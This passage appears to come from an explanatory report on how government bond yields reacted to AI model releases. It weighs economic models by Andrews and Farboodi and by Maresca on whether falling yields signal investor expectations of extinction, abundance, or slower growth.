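In their model, an average release lowered investors' expectations of growth, lowered their estimate of the chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.13 percentage points a year, or did some of both. Changes in the perceived risk of extinction are unlikely to explain the whole effect. Fifteen lasting reductions of that size would add up to 2 points a year, so unless investors' estimates rose again between releases, they would have had to start by expecting at least a 38% chance of an extreme outcome within 24 years.

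*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) later extended the study to 30 releases up to December 2025 and again found that yields fell. The falls were concentrated around releases that were good news about the pace of AI progress, as measured by a crowdsourced forecast. This makes the evidence more puzzling, because under the simple model faster progress should have raised yields.

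The model may be wrong. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a newer model by Maresca in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Investors can also want safe bonds more when the future becomes more uncertain, even if they expect to be richer on average. Andrews and Farboodi found little sign of this in their first study. A rise in rates would also be ambiguous. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) shows that rates could rise substantially before transformative AI arrives if households expect their share of its income to depend on their wealth at the time.

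Even if the simple model is right, it can't distinguish between what Andrews and Farboodi call "doom" (extinction) and "bliss" (growth so fast that nobody lacks anything). Savings are useless in both cases, so both have the same effect on every asset price in the model. Comparing shares with bonds could help to separate ordinary growth from these extremes, but a higher *δ* could still mean that investors expect either doom or bliss.
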